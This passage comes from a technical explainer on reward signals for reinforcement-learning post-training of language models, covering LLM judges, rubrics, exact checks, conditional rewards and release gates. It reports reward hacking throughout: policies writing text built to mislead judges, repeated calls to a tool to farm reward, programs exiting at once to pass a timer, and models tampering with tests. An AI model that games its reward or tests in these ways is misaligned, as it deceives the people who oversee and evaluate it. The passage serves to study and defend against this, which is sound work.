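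|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8 | 1.0 | 95 |
| Cheapest with at least 80% agreement | 99.7 | 2.7 | 82 |

The cost savings are measured against grading with a reference judge, but the gaps are measured against the best of the cheaper judges that completed training. Nobody knows how well a policy trained with Opus as the judge would have done. Some losses were also larger than the averages. On the mixed set of hard and ordinary medical tasks, the second choice trailed the best judge by 6.2 points and achieved only 46% of the possible gain.

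These averages cover only the 8-billion-parameter model, and the smaller models did worse. The table lists scores on the mixed medical tasks for some of the judges.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges (%) | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 33 | 38 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86 | 42 | 41 | 33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 84 | 37 | 36 | 26 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78 | 46 | No result | No result |
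| Gemma 4 26B | 78 | 45 | 39 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| LFM2 24B | 49 | 34 | 17 | 3 |

Training with GPT oss 20B left both smaller policies with lower overall scores than they started with. Their scores on hard tasks rose, so their scores on ordinary tasks must have fallen. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, the published weightings imply a fall from about 52 to 42 on ordinary tasks, though that part of the test had only 40 tasks.

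Some runs collapsed. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges almost as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but training with it left all three policies far below their starting scores, and the researchers don't know why.

### Why agreement did not rank the judges

Agreement helped identify LFM2 24B as a very weak judge. But agreement counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights them, and GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

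Suppose the tutor writes eight explanations, all of which use words a twelve-year-old wouldn't know. Judge A wrongly credits all eight for simple language and makes no other mistakes. It is wrong on 8 of 32 verdicts, so its agreement is 75%, but every reward rises by 0.2, so the advantages don't change. Judge B misses a false statement in two explanations and is otherwise correct. Its agreement is 94%, but those two explanations gain 0.4 each and may score higher than better ones. Judge A is therefore the better judge to train with on this question.

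Plesner and colleagues also measured agreement on a small, fixed set of answers, so their results can't show how a judge handles answers a policy learns to write. The study had no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so chance may explain some of the ranking.

With the Qwen3 8B judge excluded, agreement still accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge. For the 8-billion-parameter policy alone, with that judge included, no single measure of agreement accounted for more than about 10%.

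### Judges that policies learned to exploit

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, but for 600 steps. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much, graded answers to other benchmarks. In medicine, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

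Judges that don't use rubrics have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) in which a judge accepted or rejected answers to maths problems. In 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds, the policy collapsed into giving worthless answers that the judge accepted.

A stronger judge used only for evaluation may not reveal the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies learned to exploit them, and the larger judge's scores eventually fell. Bigger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it.

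When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the larger judge's scores kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read the answers and found that one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text designed to mislead a judge. This text misled gpt-oss-120b. It also misled GPT-4.1 in a separate benchmark, where the policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above several frontier models.

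The judges' agreement with a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, did not predict how policies would exploit them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Policies exploited both, but only training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

### Hardening the judge and the rubric

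Telling the judge what to look for does not always work. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the deception, but the judge still failed to detect it.

Retraining the judge worked better in *AdvJudge-Zero*. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning the judge on inputs that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search found other inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Nobody has tested the defence on more than one pairing of policy and judge.

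Yang and colleagues instead change the rubric at every step, dropping a random 30% to 50% of its criteria. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Late in training, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The scores still fell from their peaks, but less steeply. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubrics before training, which could complement this method.

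A developer can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no judge. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable the same answers become when the rubric is hidden. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. This measure can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

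### How both sets of results can be true

A policy can improve and exploit its judge at the same time. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Stopping the weak run at its peak would have left it 2.3 points behind, which is within the range of average gaps that Plesner and colleagues call good enough.

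The length of training probably matters too. Plesner and colleagues stopped after 50 to 100 steps, while the declines in the longer studies began after 200 or more. The step counts aren't directly comparable, however, because Plesner and colleagues used five times the learning rate of Yang and colleagues. In a more controlled test, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge eight known biases (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Gupta and Joshi report that policies began exploiting six of these biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short run can therefore end before the policy finds an exploitable error.

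The studies also measured different things. Plesner and colleagues' reference judges used the same kind of rubrics as the training judges, so they couldn't detect a policy that met the criteria while giving worse answers overall. The researchers didn't test for reward hacking, but they saw a possible sign of it. The average answer in law and finance grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training 35% to 96% of answers in these fields were cut off. The extra text could be useful detail or padding.

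Cheap judges can be accurate: Gemma 4 31B had the highest agreement of the 12 training judges in medicine and cost less than 1% as much as Opus. But accuracy doesn't fully explain why training worked with some judges and failed with others. Training with Gemma 4 26B, which had 78% agreement, produced good policies, while Mahmoud and colleagues' policy exploited GPT-4o-mini, which had 83% agreement on a different set of answers. Nobody has trained policies with both judges under the same conditions for long enough to find out whether Gemma is harder to exploit or the policies had too little time. Five of the ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

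## Choosing and combining signals for a given target

No single signal covers all three parts of the maths tutor's target, so a developer has to decide which signal should govern which part. The case for deciding by the quality of each signal has four steps:

1. Training amplifies whatever the signal accepts.
2. The harm therefore depends mainly on errors that the policy can learn to produce.
3. Exact checks make the fewest errors of this kind about the property they check.
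4. A developer should therefore use an exact check for the part of the target it covers, and other signals for the rest.

### Training amplifies whatever the signal accepts

Gupta and Joshi cite an idealised analysis in which GRPO makes a policy more likely to succeed than the model it started from. The analysis holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so "success" means only that the verifier accepted the answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of test answers the verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This pattern appeared in all five runs, each of which sampled only 320 answers. However, the starting model was already prone to this error, as 56% of its accepted answers were wrong.

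However, training can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces, and some models rarely produce the bad behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered with its tests even after fine-tuning on examples that included tampering, while two Qwen models tampered heavily. A model's existing behaviour can also affect the result more than the reward does, as when random rewards raise Qwen's maths scores. A harmless run with one model is therefore weak evidence that the same signal will be harmless with another, and developers need to know which errors their own model can make during training.

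### Errors that the policy can reproduce do the most harm

The experiments with trigger words showed this under controlled conditions, and real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. When one policy trained against a judge with this weakness, 94.26% of its outputs came to consist of only that opening.

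The overall error rate still matters. In another study in the same survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. This justifies rejecting weak judges, but accuracy doesn't reliably show which of the others will train better policies. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, yet it trained better policies. Cheap judges can also do about as well as expensive ones, as Plesner and colleagues found in short runs. A developer with a limited budget should therefore look for exploitable errors before paying for a few more points of average accuracy.

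### Exact checks can measure the wrong property

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, and policies often learn to avoid those rejections harmlessly, for example by adding a box around the answer. But a model can still exploit an exact check if it measures the wrong property. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded programs for passing their tests and for finishing within 3 milliseconds on an accurate timer, which no correct program could do. When the two rewards were added, about 98% of Qwen3-1.7B's programs exited immediately, and the model solved none of the test problems in four attempts.

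Before training, a developer can look for the least work that would pass the check. An empty program is enough to pass the timer. A guess is often enough to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, so Lanchantin and colleagues removed such questions from their maths data. They also removed proofs, which answer matching can't check well, and synthetic problems, whose answer keys might be wrong.

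Some trained models also make few false positives. On test sets with artificially corrupted answers, one maths reward model accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers, though it rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that replacing a rule with a judge trades a mild error for a dangerous one only if a policy can trigger the judge's false positives. Exact checks are therefore the default, but a developer who has tried hard to fool a judge and failed has grounds to use the judge instead.

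### Targets that no check reaches

An essay or a piece of personal advice may have no exact answer to check against. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they make similar mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

A small amount of outside information often helps more. In one study, training a model on its own majority answers collapsed unless the researchers obtained correct labels for some of the problems. Labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Medical models also scored higher on HealthBench when trained with rubrics written with access to a reference answer (35.9) than with rubrics written without one (32.0).

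If a developer has a reference answer but no program that can compare answers fairly, the policy's own probabilities can supply the reward. One method, RLPR, lets the policy reason and then measures the probability the policy assigns to each token of the reference answer. On general questions, this score ranked a good response above a bad one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule-based one. The score can still give too little credit to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

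Developers still need human judgement when they use these methods. Where preferences or rubrics supply most of the signal, developers should expect the policy to exploit some of the errors in that signal, and should plan shorter runs with more outside evaluation.

### Fresh answers matter more than the choice of algorithm

After choosing a signal, the developer has to choose how to train on it. Lanchantin and colleagues tested semi-online DPO, which falls between offline and online DPO. A copy of the policy writes the answers, and training refreshes this copy every $s$ updates. Online training has $s = 1$, while offline training never refreshes the copy.

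The table shows models trained separately for maths and for chat. GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the answer-generating copy of the model every ten updates brings most of the benefit of online training. A larger interval $s$ between refreshes lets the developer generate many answers in parallel. An interval of $s = 100$ updates worked for maths, scoring 58.9%, but was too unstable for chat. Online DPO and GRPO perform similarly, and their order on Arena-Hard depends on the judge. GRPO leads by 3.9 points when GPT-4o is the judge, while online DPO leads by 5.1 with an older GPT-4 model.

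The advantage of fresh answers is easy to understand when an exact check grades them, because each verdict adds information. It is harder to explain when the grader is a reward model trained on the same comparisons that offline DPO uses, because sampling new answers creates no new human preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions.

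They then compared the offline and online routes on a summarisation task, using DPO for both so that the algorithm couldn't explain the result. (Xu and colleagues had compared offline DPO with PPO in 2024.) Both routes used the same starting model, comparisons and settings. For the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. Online DPO still performed better than offline DPO.

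Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved the online result, so the quantity of samples probably doesn't explain the gap. Regularisation doesn't fully explain it either, since both routes used the same regulariser. Swamy and colleagues found most support for the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, a reward model can learn the simpler task from the comparisons, and online training then searches only for policies that score well under that simple reward model. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. If this explanation is right, online training should help most where people recognise a good answer more easily than they produce one. However, the evidence comes from one summarisation task.

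*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) held the prompts and the verifier fixed and compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. GRPO led by 10.9 points on a curated set of counting problems. On easy and mixed sets, where both methods also had the same number of rollouts, it led by 8.4 and 9.2 points. Giving rejection sampling three rounds of fresh samples closed only 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, so GRPO's additional use of failed answers probably explains some of the rest. The study covered one task family and one base model, with three runs per method.

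The opposite advice can apply to small models. In Li's study, a GRPO variant used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods at 0.5 billion parameters and scored slightly lower. At 1.5 billion parameters, it beat SFT by 3.6 points, probably because the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own answers. The study also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss in 100 runs. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and one was significantly worse. A developer should therefore test the signal and the source of answers before trying new loss functions.

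### How published recipes divide the work

Open recipes usually apply the signals in stages. Tülu 3, which introduced the term RLVR in 2024, used SFT, then DPO on preference pairs, then exact checks. Olmo 3, from late 2025, used the same order. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with exact rules on reasoning problems, then in a final stage that combined such rules with reward models for general requests. Plesner and colleagues cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Microsoft AI as further examples of training with verifiable rewards. They also cite reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi on rewarding style, consistency and length as well as correctness. NVIDIA's training software requires an SFT model before any of its three methods.

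A recipe's success doesn't show that its order was necessary, because developers rarely publish the alternatives. Lanchantin and colleagues tested the order directly with online DPO, keeping the maths and chat rewards the same.

| Training | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
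| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on maths first and chat last left the model worse at maths than when it started. Training on maths last kept most of the maths gain and improved the chat scores. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat scores improved because the chat benchmarks contain some maths and code, which the exact check helps with. Mixing both tasks in each batch gave the best maths score of the three combined runs. These results favour putting exact checks last or mixing them throughout, but the two-stage runs had more training in total, and all the runs started from one 8-billion-parameter model.

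Developers also can't rely on scores from one training stage to choose the best model for the next. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several supervised fine-tuning methods. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the method with the best scores before reinforcement learning produced the worst model after it. It is safer to put two or three candidates through a short reinforcement-learning run and then compare them.

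### Why a weighted sum can be gamed

Mixing tasks is simpler than mixing rewards for one answer. Suppose the developer wants the tutor to be correct and brief, and rewards each answer with the average of two scores, one for being right and one for using fewer than 200 tokens.

Suppose also that 10% of problems are so easy that a one-line answer is right. On the rest, working the problem out gives a long answer that is right 60% of the time, while guessing gives a short answer that is always wrong. Guessing then earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average. Working the problem out earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.37, although it is right on 64% of problems, while guessing is right on 10%.

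Li and colleagues derive the general form of this gap. Let $\eta$ be the chance that one answer earns both rewards, $\rho$ the chance that an honest attempt is right in the remaining cases, and $f$ the rule that combines the scores. The advantage of guessing is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

Here $f(1,0)$ is the reward for success on one score alone. The formula assumes that $f$ is symmetric in the two scores and that the easy reward is certain, so the gap is positive whenever the honest attempt can fail. Li and colleagues prove that average GRPO updates drive such a policy to guessing from any starting point.

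Giving brevity a smaller weight seems to fix the example. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, guessing earns 0.19 and working the problem out earns 0.59. But GRPO can undo this because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two are short, the rewards are two 0.1s and six 0s. The short answers then get an advantage of +1.73, the same as two correct answers in a group of eight would get if an exact check were the only reward.

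In experiments, lower weights delayed the collapse but didn't reliably prevent it. One test rewarded negative final answers, which were right for only about 5% of problems. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B still solved 61.6% of problems within four attempts, while Qwen3-1.7B solved 4.0% and gave a negative answer almost every time. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would preserve small weights, but in their main comparison Li and colleagues tested that variant only with equal weights, and it also collapsed.

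### Paying for style only when the answer is right

The remedy is to make the extra reward conditional on correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $a$ is the extra score, Li and colleagues use

$$r = c\,\frac{1 + \lambda a}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a correct and short one earns 1. If every answer in a group is wrong, they now all earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from their length. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B in maths.

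| Reward | Solved within four attempts (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.6 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 22.0 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 21.3 | 9 |
| 1 only if both right and short | 21.9 | 9 |
| Brevity paid only for right answers | 58.1 | 175 |

Giving no reward for correct but long answers also failed, so correct answers need some reward regardless of length. Compared with training on correctness alone, the conditional reward cut the length by 44% but scored about 5 points lower. For programs, a speed reward applied in the same way reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds without lowering the success rate. The experiments used artificial extra rewards of either 0 or 1, on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

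The developer must know which reward should control the others. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, because a large shift often means the policy has learned a shortcut. This method selected correctness in every test, but it requires a short training run for each reward, and a small shift doesn't prove that a reward matches the target.

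Verma's experiments with a search agent show a similar problem with more realistic rewards. The agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was a score for overlap with the right answer (F1) plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly right answers on other questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and it collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum length in case truncated answers were the cause.

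Verma then multiplied all the extra terms by a factor that depends on correctness:

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,a$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and $a$ is the sum of the bonus and the penalties. The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so partly right answers still earn some credit for good searching.

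According to Verma, the change ended this form of reward hacking. A later comparison showed a smaller effect, as an agent trained without the factor did worse but did not collapse. An agent trained on F1 alone did collapse, after making far too many searches, which suggests that the extra rewards were useful. These are one author's small-scale runs, several comparisons are unfinished, and two evaluations of the best agent gave different average scores (30.8% and 23.1%).

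Because Verma's formula makes penalties conditional, a completely wrong answer earns 0 whether the agent made one search or twenty, so training doesn't discourage wasted searches on questions the agent fails. If the penalties were unconditional, however, GRPO would favour the attempt that gave up soonest whenever every attempt in a group failed.

*ReCode* (2025) applies the same idea to step-level feedback for programming. The policy earns one reward for using the right format and another for passing the tests. It earns a third, from a model that scores its reasoning, only if the program passes, so impressive reasoning can't raise the reward for a failing program. However, the format reward doesn't depend on the tests, so when every program in a group fails, training can still reinforce format alone.

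Conditional rewards can't correct errors in the extra signal. If every answer is right and the style judge gives flattering answers higher scores, the tutor will still learn to flatter.

### Matching the signal to the target

| Target | Signal | Main cost | Main failure | Measure first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | Answer checker | A reliable answer key | Rejects right answers in other forms | Share of rejected answers that are right |
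| Working software | Unit tests | Writing and repairing tests | Accepts programs that fail on untested inputs | Share of passing programs that fail new tests |
| A proved theorem | Proof checker | Formal statements | Proves something other than the intended claim | Share of statements that an expert accepts |
| Valid steps | Step scores, paid only for right answers | Step labels | Empty or padded steps score well | Share of right answers with a faulty step |
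| A long task with stages | Final check, plus credit for progress | Reference solutions or checkpoints | Collects progress without finishing | Success rate with each part already done |
| Clarity and tone | Preference pairs or a reward model | Human comparisons | Length, flattery and false confidence | Scores for equal content in different styles |
| Expert advice | Rubric and model judge | Writing rubrics and checking judges | Meets the criteria but gets worse overall | Preferences of strong judges without the rubric |
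| Brevity or speed | Bonus paid only for right answers | A few points of accuracy | No effect if success is rare | Share of attempts that succeed |

The last column matters most before a large run, because each measurement listed there can rule out a signal using only a few hundred sampled answers. A developer should repeat each measurement on the trained policy's answers.

### The maths tutor

The tutor's developer can begin with SFT on good worked solutions, then measure how often the tutor solves each problem and how many of its rejected answers are right. If simple formatting causes many of the rejections, the developer should clean up the answers before any further training. The developer should also check a sample of solutions with right answers for faulty steps. If only 2% have one, a trained step scorer may cause more trouble than it prevents.

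Suppose the faults are common enough to matter. Let $c$ be 1 if the final answer is right, $v$ be 1 if a step judge finds no invalid line, and $e$ be a score from 0 to 1 for the explanation, from a reward model trained on comparisons by teachers and students. With equal weights, the conditional reward becomes

$$r = c\,\frac{1 + v + e}{3}$$

A right answer with valid steps and a dull explanation ($e = 0.3$) gets a reward of 0.77. A right answer with an invalid step and an engaging explanation ($e = 0.9$) gets 0.63, and any wrong answer gets 0. If the step judge is right, an invalid derivation can at most match the reward of a valid one.

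Questions such as "Why does dividing by a half double a number?" have no final number to check. The developer can score answers to these questions with preferences or a rubric alone, and mix the questions with checkable problems in every batch, as in the Meta experiment. Training on explanations in a separate final stage would risk the loss of accuracy seen in that experiment.

As the tutor improves, more groups will contain only right answers. In those groups, GRPO will train entirely on the step and explanation scores. The policy is most likely to exploit these scores when they are the only signal, so the developer needs a KL limit, a record of answer length and regular comparisons by teachers whose judgements didn't train the reward model. Skipping groups in which every answer is right and valid would be simpler, but it would give up some improvement in style.

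### A long agent task with rare success

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a large software project, using up to 40 tool calls, and succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. Hidden tests can check the result, so the table points to unit tests. But with eight attempts per task, only 3.9% of groups would contain a success. Collecting 35 such groups, the illustrative figure from the puzzle experiments, would take about 890 groups, or 7,100 attempts. At ten minutes each, that is almost 1,200 hours of agent time. The agent would also almost never receive a bonus that depends on success.

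When a model rarely succeeds, the simplest explanation is a limit in the set-up. Verma's search agent did badly on questions that needed several searches because it ran out of turns. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 points, and a more accurate description of the search tool also helped.

If the agent still fails, it needs better attempts before it can learn much from a final check. The developer can fine-tune it on successful attempts by a stronger model, or start with smaller bugs. Failed attempts can be useful too. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent on preference pairs to avoid the cost of online attempts during training. A fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task, and a strong language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst produced up to four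 pairs per task, or about 21,000 overall. Such pairs carry the evaluator's biases and become less relevant as the agent changes, so they suit the first stage of training better than the last.

Another option is on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores each token of the agent's own attempts. This gives the agent feedback even when every attempt fails, but the stronger model must be able to do the task. Verma turned to this method after reinforcement learning on whole-project bugs left a 14-billion-parameter model stable but not improving.

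The developer can also give partial credit, for example for reproducing the bug, finding the faulty file and passing some of the tests. This credit should depend on the state of the task instead of the number of successful actions. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent that made slides earned 0.01 for every successful step. One tool reviewed the slides without changing them and always reported success, so the agent learned to call it repeatedly and collect the reward without making anything. The lack of a KL penalty also contributed. If the reward were the change in progress between steps, a repeated review would earn zero.

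Suppose these measures raise the success rate to 5%. A third of groups would then contain a success, and collecting 35 such groups would take about 830 attempts. The developer can then start phasing out partial credit, because an agent that collects it without finishing the task is now a bigger risk than a final check that gives no useful signal. Semi-online training suits this stage, since updates can continue while slow attempts finish. Bonuses for speed or fewer tool calls should wait until most groups contain a success.

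The tests also need more protection than they would for the tutor, because an agent that can edit files may tamper with them. Gupta and Joshi found audits of such graders but no studies of how the graders' errors affect training. Until such studies exist, the developer should keep the tests outside the agent's environment and have someone read a sample of the successful fixes after each stage.

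## A release gate that can reject the higher-reward model

Developers can't find every fault in a training signal before training, and they can't detect the rest from the reward, because a policy that exploits a fault gets a higher reward. They need a separate release gate to decide whether a newly trained model is better than the one in use. A release gate is a fixed set of tests and pass rules, kept out of training, for comparing a candidate with a baseline, usually the current release.

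A release gate is useful only if it can reject a model that has a higher reward. It should therefore be separate from the reward, able to block a release, and versioned.

### Separate from the reward

If the gate uses the same reward model as training, any tricks the candidate model learned in training will also work on the gate, even with new prompts. So the gate needs its own test items and, if the model could exploit the training signal, its own scorer. For the maths tutor, new problems may be enough to test the final answers, because an answer checker rarely accepts a wrong answer. The steps and explanations need a different judge from the one used in training, such as a panel of teachers.

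The gate should keep some parts of the training setup. Verma requires it to format prompts exactly as training did, because a different template can make a sound model look broken. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* notes that developers increasingly use the same environment code for training and testing. This saves work and avoids mismatches, but it carries any fault in the training grader into the gate. A developer could share the code that formats prompts and runs tools, and write a separate grader for the gate.

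The developer should also keep gate results out of day-to-day training decisions, because repeated use gradually turns the gate into another training signal.

### A veto instead of another score

Averaging the gate's results has the same weakness as summing rubric criteria, because a gain on one test can offset a loss on another. Suppose the new tutor's explanations score 8 points higher with students, but its accuracy falls 3 points. The average rises 2.5 points, so the less accurate tutor replaces the old one.

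A veto sets a separate limit for each test. The developer releases candidate B in place of baseline A only if

$$s_k(B) - s_k(A) \ge -\tau_k \quad \text{for every blocking test } k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on test $k$ and $\tau_k$ is the largest drop the developer will tolerate. If the limit for accuracy is 1 point, the new tutor fails, however much students like it.

A veto also gives the policy less to exploit. If the gate's score were part of the reward, thousands of updates would train the policy to raise that score, which could teach it to exploit the gate's errors. A single pass-or-fail verdict on a finished model reveals at most one bit of information about the test.

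The main objection is that a veto can block a much better model over a small loss. A developer might accept losing 2 points on trivia to gain 20 on mathematics. Vetoes therefore suit properties that the developer isn't willing to trade away. Among the models that pass, the developer can weigh price and speed against each other.

### Why the gate needs a version

A model's test score also depends on how it is measured, especially on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two harnesses, with both sets of results published on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must learn to play without instructions. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness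 also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At maximum effort, changing the harness alone adds 35.9 points.

A gate that mixed scores from the two harnesses could give the wrong result. For example, if the baseline is Astra at maximum effort and the candidate is Astra with no reasoning effort, the candidate is 27.5 points worse when both are run in the Standard harness. It would look 34.0 points better if the candidate's score came from the Provider Adapter and the baseline's from the Standard harness.

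News coverage of the launch, including TNW's own, made this kind of comparison. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the figures that spread were 99.9% for Astra with the Provider Adapter and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, with the Standard harness. Astra's best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%.

To repair such a comparison, the developer has to run both models again under the new version of the harness. Adding a fixed correction to the old score wouldn't work, because the harness's effect varies with reasoning effort and between models. It raises Astra's score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 61.5 points with no reasoning effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public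 games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A gate for a product should probably use the harness that customers will get, while ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

Less visible parts of the set-up can also change results. Lambert cites a case in which bugs in the software serving Kimi K2, an open model, kept its tool-call success rate below 20%. Fixing them raised the rate to 99.9% without changing the weights. Making time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, by 6 to 15 points. Verma found that calculating a KL distance in 32-bit instead of 64-bit precision changed a gate decision.

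### When the test items are wrong

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows why the items and answer keys also need versions. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected edition, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, on 12 June. It had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark.

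The corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. A candidate tested on the new edition would therefore have an unfair advantage over a baseline tested on the old one. Epoch rescored a selection of older models on the corrected problems.

Smaller corrections can matter just as much to a strict gate. The hardest tier of the old edition had 48 private problems, each worth 2.1 points, so one faulty problem could change a score by more than a 1-point tolerance. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faults found in that tier in January 2026. One was in the grader, so Epoch regraded saved answers. The other was in a problem statement, and Epoch reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Two months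 earlier, it had raised the token budget tenfold and rerun a selection of recent models. Epoch gave each change a new version number.

Epoch's practice suggests how much a developer has to repeat after each kind of change.

| Part of the version | What to record | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Exact questions and answer key | Rerun both models on reworded questions, and regrade where only the key changed |
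| Scorer | Grading code, or the judge model and its instructions | Regrade both models' saved answers |
| Harness | Prompt template, tools, memory, time limits and serving software | Rerun both models on every item |
| Sampling settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, token limit and attempts per item | Rerun both models on every item |
| Thresholds | Which tests block a release, and the tolerated drops | Set them before seeing the next candidate's scores |
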